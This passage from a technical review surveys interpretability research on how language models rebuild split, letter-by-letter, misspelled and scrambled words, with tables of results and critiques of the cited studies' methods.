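| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
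| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize the ranges as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest model, Pythia 410M, needs fewer layers than any model with learned positions. The training text and tokenizer don't seem to explain it either. GPT-J and GPT-Neo both use GPT-2's tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, but GPT-J has put two-piece words back together by layer 1 and GPT-Neo by layer 5.

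Still, the twelve existing models differ in many ways at once, and nobody in this study trained the same model with two kinds of position encoding. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that rotary encoding lets a head attend to exactly the previous token, while a model with absolute positions first has to work out which token that is. Kamoda and colleagues' results complicate this explanation a little, because GPT-2 Small already attends to nearby, related tokens in its first layer. But in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, the last piece closes only 2.3% of the gap by layer 1. If the first layers of all the GPT-2 models behave alike, finding the right piece early isn't enough to assemble the word early.

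BLOOM uses ALiBi, which also gives attention direct information about distance, yet it needs as many layers as GPT-2 XL when a word is split into four pieces. Busigin and Pinter attribute this to ALiBi marking positions less sharply than rotary encoding does, but this is hard to check with only one ALiBi model in the set.

### Retrieval or composition

Kaplan and colleagues agree with Busigin and Pinter that attention gathers information from the pieces and that the MLP blocks then produce the word. But Kaplan and colleagues think the MLPs retrieve a stored representation of the word, while Busigin and Pinter think the MLPs compute it by a continuous transformation of the pieces.

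Kaplan and colleagues observed that MLP outputs begin to resemble the whole word's embedding a few layers before the residual stream does. To test whether these outputs matter, they split words such as "eating" into eat · ing and removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the whole word, which came from only about 5% of layers. The share of words they could decode at the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

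Part of this result is unavoidable. Removing the vectors that point toward a word's embedding makes the remaining sum point toward it less, however the model produced those vectors. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for the capitals of countries, and it answered 95% correctly when the country names were whole and 88% when they were split into two pieces. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy on the split names to 74%, and removing the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. This is good evidence that the model uses these outputs to identify the country, but it doesn't show whether the MLPs looked them up or computed them.

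Busigin and Pinter's main evidence against retrieval is an experiment in which they multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1, the normal strength, and then declined. They argue that the smooth curve rules out retrieval, which would have produced a sudden jump.

This argument is weaker than they suggest. They scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. If the MLP had looked up a stored vector for "poor", multiplying by 0.5 would add half of that vector, and canonicity could still rise smoothly. An average over many words can also look smooth when individual words jump at different points. A better test would change the MLP's input gradually, for example by blending the attention signal from "po" with the one from "err", and check whether the output for individual words changes gradually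 or abruptly.

The two positions are also closer than their labels make them sound. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. They contrast this with a dictionary that has one entry per word. But a model can't work out every meaning from the pieces alone. Feucht and colleagues point out that "pat" and "rolling" don't predict the meaning of "patrolling". The weights therefore have to contain some information about particular words, even if the calculation that uses it is continuous. Gurnee and colleagues' overlapping neurons are one way to combine the two, since each neuron responds to many sequences and only the combination of neurons identifies one.

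The studies seem to disagree about timing as well. Busigin and Pinter find that two-piece words are mostly put back together in layers 1 and 2, while Kaplan and colleagues find that the MLPs' role begins around layers 3 and 4 and that the whole word is easiest to decode around layer 15. Much of this disagreement probably comes from what they measure. Patching shows when the last piece has enough information to determine the later result, but its vector can take several more layers to resemble the word's entry in the embedding table, which is what decoding detects.

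### Predicting success from an early layer

If the outcome depends mostly on early layers, it should be possible to predict it there. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and averaged the vectors at the last piece for each group. Their probe is the direction from one average to the other:

d = (average of successes − average of failures) ÷ length of that difference

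The probe scores a new split by how far its vector points along d. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, this score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, the probe did no better than chance. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

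The direction found with isolated words also worked on different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91 in Llama 2 7B. It worked less well in deeper layers, presumably because by then the vector at the last piece also contains information about the rest of the sentence.

These numbers come from an easier task than predicting the outcome for any split, because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of cases. The probe may also rely partly on which piece comes last. Splits that end in a lone "n" or "d", for example, often fail, so a probe that had only learned to recognize such endings would do fairly well. Busigin and Pinter put all the splits of a word in either the training data or the test data, but the same pieces could appear in both. They suggest that a probe like theirs could be used before a model finishes its answer to flag failures caused by tokenization, though they haven't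 tested this.

### Words that are never a single token

The main limit of Busigin and Pinter's work is that it covers only words that also exist as single tokens, because canonicity requires a single token for comparison. A model trained on canonical tokenizations has also rarely seen artificial splits like po · or, but it may have seen Hawai · i thousands of times and learned that particular pair, so the same mechanism might not handle both.

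Recent results suggest that naturally split words are at least put back together at a similar depth. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) used human ratings of how closely related the words in 6,607 pairs are. The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and the similarity of the words' vectors.

| Vectors compared | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
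|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, embedding table | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Multi-token words, embedding table | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Multi-token words, last piece at layers 5 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The embeddings of a multi-token word's pieces carry little information about its meaning, but by layers 5 to 6 the vector at the last piece represents meaning almost as well as a single-token word's embedding. Single-token words improved by at most 0.06 over the same layers, so the gain isn't just a general effect of processing. When Oskin reversed the pieces, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the normal one, so their order matters too. Disabling the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3 greatly weakened the model's ability to distinguish multi-token words. This fits Busigin and Pinter's account of the MLP, but Oskin did not use matched pairs to separate the contributions of attention and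 the MLP.

Kaplan and colleagues offer evidence that models can use these assembled vectors as words. They converted the vectors for naturally split words into new vocabulary entries for Llama 2 7B and briefly trained only those entries. On Wikipedia text, the model then predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model. When they instead built the new entries by averaging the embeddings of the pieces, the model predicted 47.3% correctly.

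Busigin and Pinter converted every word to lower case before choosing their splits, so their results don't show whether a split word in capitals, such as SIGN · ATURE, ends up with a vector like that of "signature". A researcher could test this with the same paired design by using the lower-case word's vector as the target and allowing for whatever part of the difference marks the capitals.

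## How models read letter-by-letter, misspelled and scrambled words

Language models can often read a word that is split into single letters, and often one that is misspelled. These are separate problems. Re-cut text has the same characters divided into different tokens, as when a model receives "young" as y · oung. In altered text, the characters themselves change, as when someone types "youneg", which the tokenizer may split into you · neg.

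*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines a re-cut version of a text as any token sequence, other than the canonical tokenization, that decodes to the same string. If the vocabulary contains all the necessary pieces, "now" can be tokenized in four ways: now, n · ow, no · w and n · o · w. Because the string stays the same, any change in the model's output must come from the tokenization.

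Altered text has no such guarantee. A typo changes the spelling, usually changes the tokens, and can produce a different word. By this definition, "n o w" is altered text because it contains two extra spaces. Its tokens (n · ␣o · ␣w) differ from those of "now" re-cut into letters (n · o · w), so experiments on re-cut letters are only indirect evidence about text typed with spaces between the letters.

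Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how far the vector at the end of a prompt moved when they split the prompt into different tokens or added typos. They tested OLMo 2 7B on prompts from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. During pretraining, the average displacement shrank for both changes in every layer they plotted except the last. But the vectors they call the last layer are those of the layer before it after a rescaling step. If the displacement shrinks before rescaling and grows after it, part of the shrinkage may only mean that the vectors became shorter.

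The finished chat model wrote working programs more often from prompts with typos than from re-cut prompts. Jain and colleagues suggest that visible changes to the text push the model toward a wider range of solutions. A simpler explanation is that re-cutting disturbed more of the prompt, since it added more tokens than the typos did. A typo isn't always harder for a model to read than a re-cut word, and the two are hard to compare unless a study controls how much of the text changes.

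### Recovering words from single letters

Yang and colleagues studied the extreme form of re-cut text, where every character is its own token. They gave multiple-choice questions in this form to Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and measured a recovery score, the share of a question's normal tokens that they could decode from the letters. Across four sets of questions, the score peaked at 96–97% in Gemma, 51–55% in Qwen and 56–71% in Llama.

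Gemma recovers most words in its early layers, while Llama recovers only about a quarter there and most of the rest in its middle and late layers. The patterns look similar when the researchers split words at random points instead of into single letters, so word recovery isn't specific to letter-by-letter input.

To find out whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. At each letter of a word, they changed the residual stream h to

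h′ = h − (h · w) × w

where w is the word's output vector. If w has length 1, this removes exactly the part of h that points along w and leaves the rest alone. For the letters of "natural", for instance, it removes whatever points toward the output "natural". The researchers chose a starting layer and repeated the removal in every layer from there to the end.

When Yang and colleagues removed words from the early layers onward, where words first become decodable, accuracy fell substantially in all three models. As they moved the starting layer later, accuracy recovered quickly and then leveled off. In Llama, removing words from the early layers onward greatly reduced accuracy, although only about a quarter of the words were decodable there. Removing them after most had become decodable hardly mattered. Yang and colleagues conclude that by then the model has already used the words decodable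 in early layers to understand the question, and that those decodable only later are largely redundant.

The results fit that account, but starting the removal in an earlier layer also means intervening in more layers, which could by itself cause more damage. Removing the words in one narrow band of layers at a time would separate the two explanations. Yang and colleagues also report no control in which they removed an unrelated word's direction from the vectors for the same letters, so some of the damage could come from changing those vectors at all, regardless of which word was removed.

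### Blocking attention within a word

A model can only combine letters into a word if information moves between them. Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the letters of the same word, which they call in-group attention, by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity so that the weights became zero. The letters of "natural", for example, could no longer attend to each other, but they could still attend to the letters of earlier words, and later words could still attend to them.

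Blocking in-group attention from an early layer to the end of the network greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking it only from a later layer onward had a much smaller effect. As with the removal experiment, starting earlier also affects more layers, which could account for some of the difference. To avoid this problem, Yang and colleagues ran a second test in which they blocked in-group attention in only the first five layers and measured recovery in all layers. Recovery fell in every model and on every set of questions, even though the letters could attend to each other freely from the sixth layer on. Later layers therefore don't fully compensate for the attention blocked in early layers.

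Recovery fell but didn't disappear, and one example may show why. Yang and colleagues gave a model the question "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". These are some of the model's most likely answers:

| Answer | Normal attention | Attention within "France" blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 99.98% | 18.1% |
| Rome | below 0.01% | 16.9% |
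| Berlin | below 0.01% | 11.7% |
| Madrid | below 0.01% | 6.6% |
| Toronto | below 0.01% | 4.7% |
| Frankfurt | below 0.01% | 3.8% |

The model still favored cities, so the intervention didn't simply break it. But it had mostly lost the information about which country the question named. Paris stayed in first place, perhaps because later positions, such as the question mark, could still draw on the six separate letters. The presence of Frankfurt, which isn't a capital but shares its first four letters with France, also suggests that some information about the letters got through. This example illustrates the effect, but a single question can't show how large it usually is.

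The mask may also have stopped each letter from attending to its own position. Yang and colleagues' formula covers every pair of positions within a word, including a letter paired with itself. If they implemented it as written, part of the damage could come from masking those self-pairs.

Despite these reservations, the masking results fit well with Busigin and Pinter's findings for words split into two to six pieces, where early attention carries information to the last piece, partly through the pieces in between. Letter-by-letter reading looks like the same process with more pieces. But Yang and colleagues didn't identify the attention heads involved, so nobody has yet shown that the same heads are used in both cases.

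### Why the recovery score doesn't predict accuracy

Qwen loses far less accuracy than Llama on letter-by-letter questions, although it recovers fewer of the tokens. On the science questions of ARC-Easy, Qwen recovers 54% of tokens and loses 2 points of accuracy, while Llama recovers 70% and loses 36 points. On a set of commonsense questions, the two recover similar shares, 51% and 56%, but Qwen loses 9 points and Llama 33. If models answer such questions by recovering words, one might expect the model that recovers more words to lose less accuracy.

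Given these results, the peak score can't be used to compare how well different models read letters. The results don't contradict the removal and masking experiments, which compare each model with itself. A model can depend on recovered words even if the share that researchers can decode predicts its accuracy poorly.

Yang and colleagues argue that recovered words help only if the model recovers them early enough, and that Llama recovers most of its 70% too late. They support this with more models from the same families. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, and its letter-by-letter column is the normal accuracy minus the loss they report.

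| Model | Normal tokens | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.5% | 25.1% |

Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models recover more words in early layers and lose less accuracy. We would expect this if the argument is right, but larger models are also better at most other things, and the comparison includes only three Qwen models and two Gemma models.

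Mistral 7B is a more serious problem for the argument. Yang and colleagues describe its recovery across layers as broadly comparable to that of Qwen2.5 7B, yet Qwen answers 93% of the letter-by-letter questions correctly and Mistral answers 25%, about what guessing would give with four options. Timing therefore can't explain the difference between them, and recovering words, though it may be necessary for answering, evidently isn't enough. Mistral may decode the words and then fail to connect them, or the long row of single letters may disrupt something else it needs, such as following the format of the question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no architectural feature they examined explains the differences between model families.

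Qwen's low score needs a different explanation, because blocking attention within words reduced its accuracy too, which means it does have to combine letters. The decoding method probably misses some of the words Qwen recovers. The method compares hidden states with the input embedding table, but Qwen2.5 7B has a separate output table, so it could miss hidden states that already point toward a word's output embedding. Gemma 2 9B uses one table for both, and its scores are close to 100%. Separate tables can't be the full explanation, though, because the two smaller Qwen models also use one table for both and recover fewer words in early layers than the 7B model does.

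### Neurons that respond to typos

Typos usually change a word's tokens as well as its letters, so a component that becomes active on misspelled text may just be responding to a split word. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) designed a control for this in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They asked ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to name a word from its dictionary definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly with high confidence, so accuracy started at 100%. They then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word of each definition. Accuracy fell to 69% in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, and to 96% in Qwen2.5 32B, the largest.

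As a control, they re-cut the clean definitions into as many tokens as the misspelled versions had. If the typo turned "young" into you · neg, the control might be y · oung. They scored each neuron by

score = activation on typos − the larger of (activation on clean text, activation on re-cut text)

A neuron that responds equally to any split word scores about zero. The researchers called the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons".

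All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama and Qwen had more in their late layers. Tsuji and colleagues infer from earlier research on each group of layers that the early and late layers fix typos using nearby text, and that the middle layers use the wider context. They didn't test this by varying the context. The score used to identify typo neurons is also a raw difference in activation, so layers where neurons take larger values will contribute more typo neurons, whatever those neurons do.

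The researchers set the output of the typo neurons to zero and repeated the task to see what those neurons contribute. The table shows how far each model's accuracy fell from its level with all neurons active.

| Model | Points lost on clean definitions | Points lost on definitions with a typo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 | 23 |
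| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7 | 11 |

Removing the same number of random neurons lowered scores by at most 3 points, except in Llama 3.2 1B, where it lowered them by 8 or 9. So the typo neurons matter more than average neurons. Removing neurons that existed to repair typos should hurt performance on misspelled text much more than on clean text, but six of the ten models lost more on the clean definitions, and only three Qwen models lost clearly more on the misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably also handle general grammar or word structure.

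The random neurons are also a weak baseline. The typo neurons were selected for unusually high activity, and switching off highly active neurons may hurt performance on any task. A better comparison would use neurons that are equally active on ordinary text but don't respond to typos.

High activity can also be a sign of damage rather than repair. Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 misspelled definitions that Gemma 2 still answered correctly with 100 that it got wrong. In the 9B and 27B models, the failures involved more typo neurons in the early layers. In all three Gemma models, the successes involved more of them between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network. The neurons in that range are the best candidates for doing the repair, although the comparison is correlational and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

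### Heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues used a similar score for attention heads, based on how far each head's attention differs from an even spread over all earlier tokens. Nearly all the heads that changed most on misspelled text spread their attention more widely. The researchers take this as evidence that models correct typos by using the wider context. A head might also spread its attention because the token it usually attends to is missing, in which case the change would be an effect of the typo rather than part of the correction.

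The removal experiments don't settle this. In Gemma 2 27B, removing the 22 strongest typo heads lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, but removing 22 random heads lowered it to 33%. In all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, removing either typo heads or random heads lowered accuracy to 18% or less, even on clean text. When removing random heads leaves a model barely able to do the task, the experiment can't show much about typos. Removing typo heads did hurt Qwen2.5 3B much more than removing random heads, but the loss was about the same on clean text (54 points) as on misspelled text (51 points).

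Attention maps from one example suggest that the typo heads include both heads that help repair a typo and heads that the typo disrupts. Tsuji and colleagues changed "not refined or processed", the definition of "unrefined", to "not refined or pbrocessed" and examined the typo heads of Gemma 2 9B. One head in an early layer normally tracks sentence boundaries, and they judged that the typo had disrupted it. Another, three layers later, linked words with related meanings, which could help the model work out "processed" from "refined". The researchers point out that their scoring method can't distinguish between these two kinds of head, which is why both qualified as typo heads.

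### Scrambled letters and context

When a word's inner letters are scrambled, a model might still recognize the word from its letters or guess it from the sentence. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, varied the scrambling and the context separately. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters on 7,556 text samples, choosing words of at least ten letters that are normally a single token. They kept each word's first and last letters in place and scrambled anywhere from none to all of the rest. Scrambling half of them turned "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. To vary the context, they replaced anywhere from none to all of the other words with underscores.

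Wang and colleagues measured success much as Busigin and Pinter measured canonicity, by comparing the last piece of the scrambled word with the normal single token, but they did this in every layer. The similarity began low and rose through the network, reaching about 0.5 in the last layer for fully scrambled words. They describe this as 30% behind words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled, which would put those words at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

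The amount of context barely affected the score at any level of scrambling, even when the words were fully scrambled. The score dropped slightly when the researchers removed all context from lightly scrambled words. They had expected the models to rely more on context as the letters became less useful, as human readers do.

The finding doesn't show that models ignore context in general. The vector at the last piece of a word can contain information only from the text up to that point, so text after the word couldn't have helped. The model might also use context at later positions, such as when it answers a question about the sentence. And context has little to add for long words, because they are easy to identify from their letters. Hardly any other English word has the same set of letters as "relationship", for example.

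Context should matter more for words such as "form" and "from", which look the same to a reader who ignores the order of the inner letters. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) counted such words in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of English. Only 1,372 of its roughly 1.1 million distinct word forms share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters with another form. These make up about 2.5% of the text because some of them are very common.

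Sperduti and Moreo then hid these words in 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions, choose between the possible words. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time. So context is usually enough to decide between "form" and "from", although always choosing the more common word would also score well, and the study doesn't report that baseline. BERT also saw the text after the gap and had only a few candidates to choose from. The experiment shows that a model can identify these words from context, but Wang and colleagues found that Llama uses little of the context at one position for long words.

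Wang and colleagues' similarity score also needs more support. They tested whether a lower score went with a larger change in the model's predictions, and it did for nearly all the words when the difference in scrambling was greatest. But that comparison is between a fully scrambled word and the original, which by definition has a similarity of 1 and no change in its predictions, so any scrambled word would pass. Only comparisons between two scrambled versions really test the score, and these showed weaker agreement. They also didn't compare scrambled words with unrelated words in the same sentence, so it's hard to say how much recognition a similarity of 0.5 represents.

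Finally, Wang and colleagues looked for attention heads that respond to the form of a word. For each head, they measured how much attention the last piece of a word gives to all the pieces of that word, including itself. The total rose with the amount of scrambling in all three models. In the 1B model, two heads in the first layer attended strongly to scrambled words but little to normal ones, and three heads in the last layer attended strongly to both. The researchers call these heads form-sensitive and think they extract information about spelling. However, a scrambled word has more pieces than the original single token, which alone can raise the total. The researchers also didn't disable any of the heads to see whether the model stopped recognizing the words.

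### Repair and ordinary reading

A component dedicated to repairing misspelled words would matter for altered text but not for clean or re-cut text. None of these studies has found one. Tsuji and colleagues came closest to testing for one, because they used re-cut text to select their typo neurons. But when they switched the neurons off, they measured accuracy only on clean and misspelled definitions. Measuring it on re-cut definitions too would show whether the neurons help with misspelling in particular or with any word split into unfamiliar pieces.

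More likely, models read misspelled words mostly with the same components they use for ordinary ones. Normal text is full of names and rare words that are split into several pieces, so a model constantly has to work out a word from its parts. The two heads that Wang and colleagues found in the first layer behave as if they do this for any split word. A typo makes the same task harder because some of the pieces are wrong. On this view, the model combines whatever pieces it has, without first noticing the mistake and correcting it, and the result is often close enough to the intended word.

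That would also explain why a model's tolerance for misspelling has no clear boundary. In Wang and colleagues' results, similarity to the normal word declined gradually as they scrambled more letters. In the 70B model, unlike the others, similarity for heavily scrambled words rose and then fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large model ends up treating such a string as unrelated to the original word. Late-layer vectors are also used to predict the next token, so the fall could instead mean that the model predicts different text after a scrambled word, such as more scrambled words.

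### What remains of the misspelling

Even when a model recovers the intended word, its internal state can reflect that the text was unusual. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, studied this in four models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Korean writing combines letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, so a typing error can turn one valid syllable into another or leave letters outside any block.

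Lee and Lee compared models' vectors at the end of misspelled questions with those at the end of clean ones. They drew one axis from the average clean question that the model answered correctly to the average one that it got wrong, and a second axis, at right angles to the first, toward the average misspelled question. Even the misspelled questions that the model answered correctly had shifted along the second axis, though its definition guarantees a shift only for the average of all misspelled questions. The models had therefore represented the misspelling separately from whether they could answer.

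A simple probe could also detect misspelling. Lee and Lee trained it on three types of typo and tested it on a fourth type in a different set of questions. Its average AUROC was between 0.905 and 0.943, depending on the model. The hardest typos to detect were those that dropped a syllable's final letter, which always leaves a well-formed syllable. Even for these, the AUROC was at least 0.84 in every model, so the probe wasn't relying only on loose letters. It may still have been detecting unusual tokens rather than misspelling, because Lee and Lee didn't test it on correctly spelled questions split into unfamiliar tokens.

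## Where the merging fails

Researchers can measure how badly merging fails by giving a model ordinary questions in an unusual form and counting how many more it gets wrong. Most of these tests change only how the text is split into tokens.

### What unusual segmentation costs

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed how the questions in 20 benchmarks were split into tokens, then tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained to answer requests) on them. They split the text either letter by letter or at random, with every segmentation finer than the canonical one equally likely. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

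| Model | Random splits | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These are high scores for input that the models almost never saw in training, but they somewhat overstate how well the models handled it, because a model that guesses also keeps part of its score. On ARC-Easy, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with single-letter tokens, so it kept 43% of its score. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, and OLMo 2 kept only 19% of its lead over guessing. On Winogrande, Qwen scored 46% even with normal tokens, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the share it kept there doesn't measure how well it handled the unfamiliar input.

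Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout to vary how finely the text was split, by changing the share of merges that the tokenizer skipped. Models generally did worse as the pieces became smaller. Their scores fell less when they wrote a short answer than when they picked an option. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because a model writing freely soon has some of its own normally tokenized text in its context.

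### Tasks that become easier

Merging letters into words makes some details harder for a model to access. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks that depend on such details and tested Llama 3.1 8B on them. For the first three, they gave the model single letters.

| Task | Normal tokens | Re-cut tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Invent words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
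| Choose the right description of a program | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

For the arithmetic, only the grouping of digits changed. Llama's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849 · 207 · 991 · 3. Splitting from the right nearly doubled accuracy. It gives 8 · 492 · 079 · 913, where the groups stand for billions, millions, thousands and units, as in numbers written with commas.

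Zheng and colleagues suggest that single letters give the model more direct access to spelling. That explains the counting result better than the larger programming result, because the programming task is to work out what the code does.

### Base models copy the apparent mistakes

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further to answer requests, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. Zheng and colleagues found that models seem to become able to cope with re-cut text at this point.

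Researchers gave models from several stages of training open-ended requests split into individual letters. At most 32% of the words in the replies from the base models of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 were among the 10,000 most common English words. When someone who likes to host guests asked for a recipe, a base model's reply mentioned "haviin gauests at your hoome", so the model had picked up the topic but couldn't write normally about it. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' replies were much more fluent.

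Zheng and colleagues ran two further tests that separated reading from writing, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When asked to repeat a re-cut word with any typos corrected, the base model succeeded 91% of the time and the tuned model 92%. When shown a real misspelling beside a correctly spelled but re-cut word and asked which was misspelled, the base model was right 48% of the time and the tuned model 56%, where guessing gives 50%.

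Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models process re-cut text correctly but treat it as if it were full of spelling mistakes. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it makes mistakes too. The tuned model has learned to write well regardless of how the request is written.

This is plausible, but repeating a word doesn't require knowing what it means. The base model's reply about guests is better evidence of understanding. A score near 50% on the misspelling test could also mean that the models can't do that task at all. Running the same test with normally tokenized words would check this.

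A training experiment supports the part about style. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, on requests and responses. When it then answered letter-by-letter requests, 79% of the words it wrote were common English words. Without markers between request and response, the figure was 7%. Simple "Question" and "Answer" labels worked about as well as the usual markers. When the researchers kept the markers but trained the model on single responses cut in two, so that the second half continued the first, the figure was 18%. The model apparently has to learn that the response is a separate turn, which needn't resemble the request.

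A fluent answer is poor evidence that a model treats an unusual form of a word as the ordinary one. Lee and Lee's results on Korean typos fit this, since the models answered misspelled questions correctly while their hidden states still showed the misspelling.

### Other languages lose more

English is an easy case because it takes up a large share of most vocabularies and training data. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi tested models in 27 languages on six kinds of task. The table shows losses relative to the normal score.

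| Model | Normal score | Loss with random splits | Loss letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Zheng and colleagues observed that stronger models handled re-cut text better, but general ability doesn't fully explain robustness here. Llama and Qwen are about equally strong with normal tokens, but Llama loses more than twice as much as Qwen when the text is re-cut. Gemma is the strongest of the three, but it loses more than Qwen on single letters.

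Size does seem to help within one model family. The loss on multilingual math problems fell from 21% for Qwen3 4B to 16% for Qwen3 14B, although the normal score hardly changed.

Ghosh and Jyothi explain the differences between languages largely by fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word. Where the tokenizer already cuts most words into pieces, a model has more assembling to do, and re-cutting may leave it with less to work from. To test this, they fitted a model of the form

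log-odds of a correct answer on re-cut text = a + b × (correct on normal text) + c × (tokens per word)

to science questions. A negative c means that questions with more fragmented words are more likely to fail. For English, c was −1.11, so one extra token per word would cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third (e to the power −1.11 is 0.33). For Chinese it was −0.97. For Basque and Italian it was only about −0.14, which would lower the odds by 13%.

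This support is weaker than it looks because the calculation compares questions within one language, so it doesn't directly test why Basque loses more than English. Fragmented questions also tend to contain rarer words, which could be harder for reasons other than fragmentation. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of fragmentation from that of other factors, such as the amount of training text in each language.

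Some languages whose words are heavily fragmented show the opposite pattern. Qwen's tokenizer splits Kannada and Gujarati almost into single characters, yet Qwen's performance fell only a little when Ghosh and Jyothi split the text completely into characters.

| Language | Qwen3 8B: normal | Qwen3 8B: single characters | Gemma 3 12B: normal | Gemma 3 12B: single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
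| Kannada | 47.4% | 43.8% | 56.7% | 39.6% |
| Gujarati | 54.3% | 52.8% | 60.8% | 50.3% |

A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 possible tokenizations with Qwen's vocabulary and about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's. Qwen's usual tokenization of Gujarati is already close to single characters. A segmentation's distance from those the model saw in training therefore probably matters most, and having many tokens per word is harmful mainly when it is unusual for that language.

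Re-segmented text also has more tokens, which could itself make questions harder. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi used segmentations with at most 5% more tokens than normal. Accuracy still fell by an average of about 3 points across 24 languages. The largest drop was almost 8 points, in Hungarian, while accuracy hardly changed in English and rose slightly in French. They take this as evidence that the changed boundaries cause much of the loss. But limiting the added length also limits how many words can change, so the test can't show how much of the larger losses comes from length.

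Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions, each segmented in 30 different ways, but this didn't narrow the accuracy gap between randomly and normally split questions. Averaged over all the languages tested, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split questions and from 78.3% to 81.8% on normally split ones. Training on 30 identical copies of each question gave nearly the same improvement.

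### Tokens the model hardly saw

Unusual pieces caused the failures described so far, but a word's normal tokenization can also cause trouble when it contains an under-trained token. Such a token is in the vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in the training text, so the model had little chance to learn what it stands for or which other forms it belongs with.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find such tokens from a model's parameters. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every training step. If a token never occurs in the training data, its embedding row gets no other updates and drifts toward zero, so an unusually short row is a warning sign. For models that use one embedding table for both input and output, Land and Bartolo instead measured how close a token's vector was to those of tokens known to be unused.

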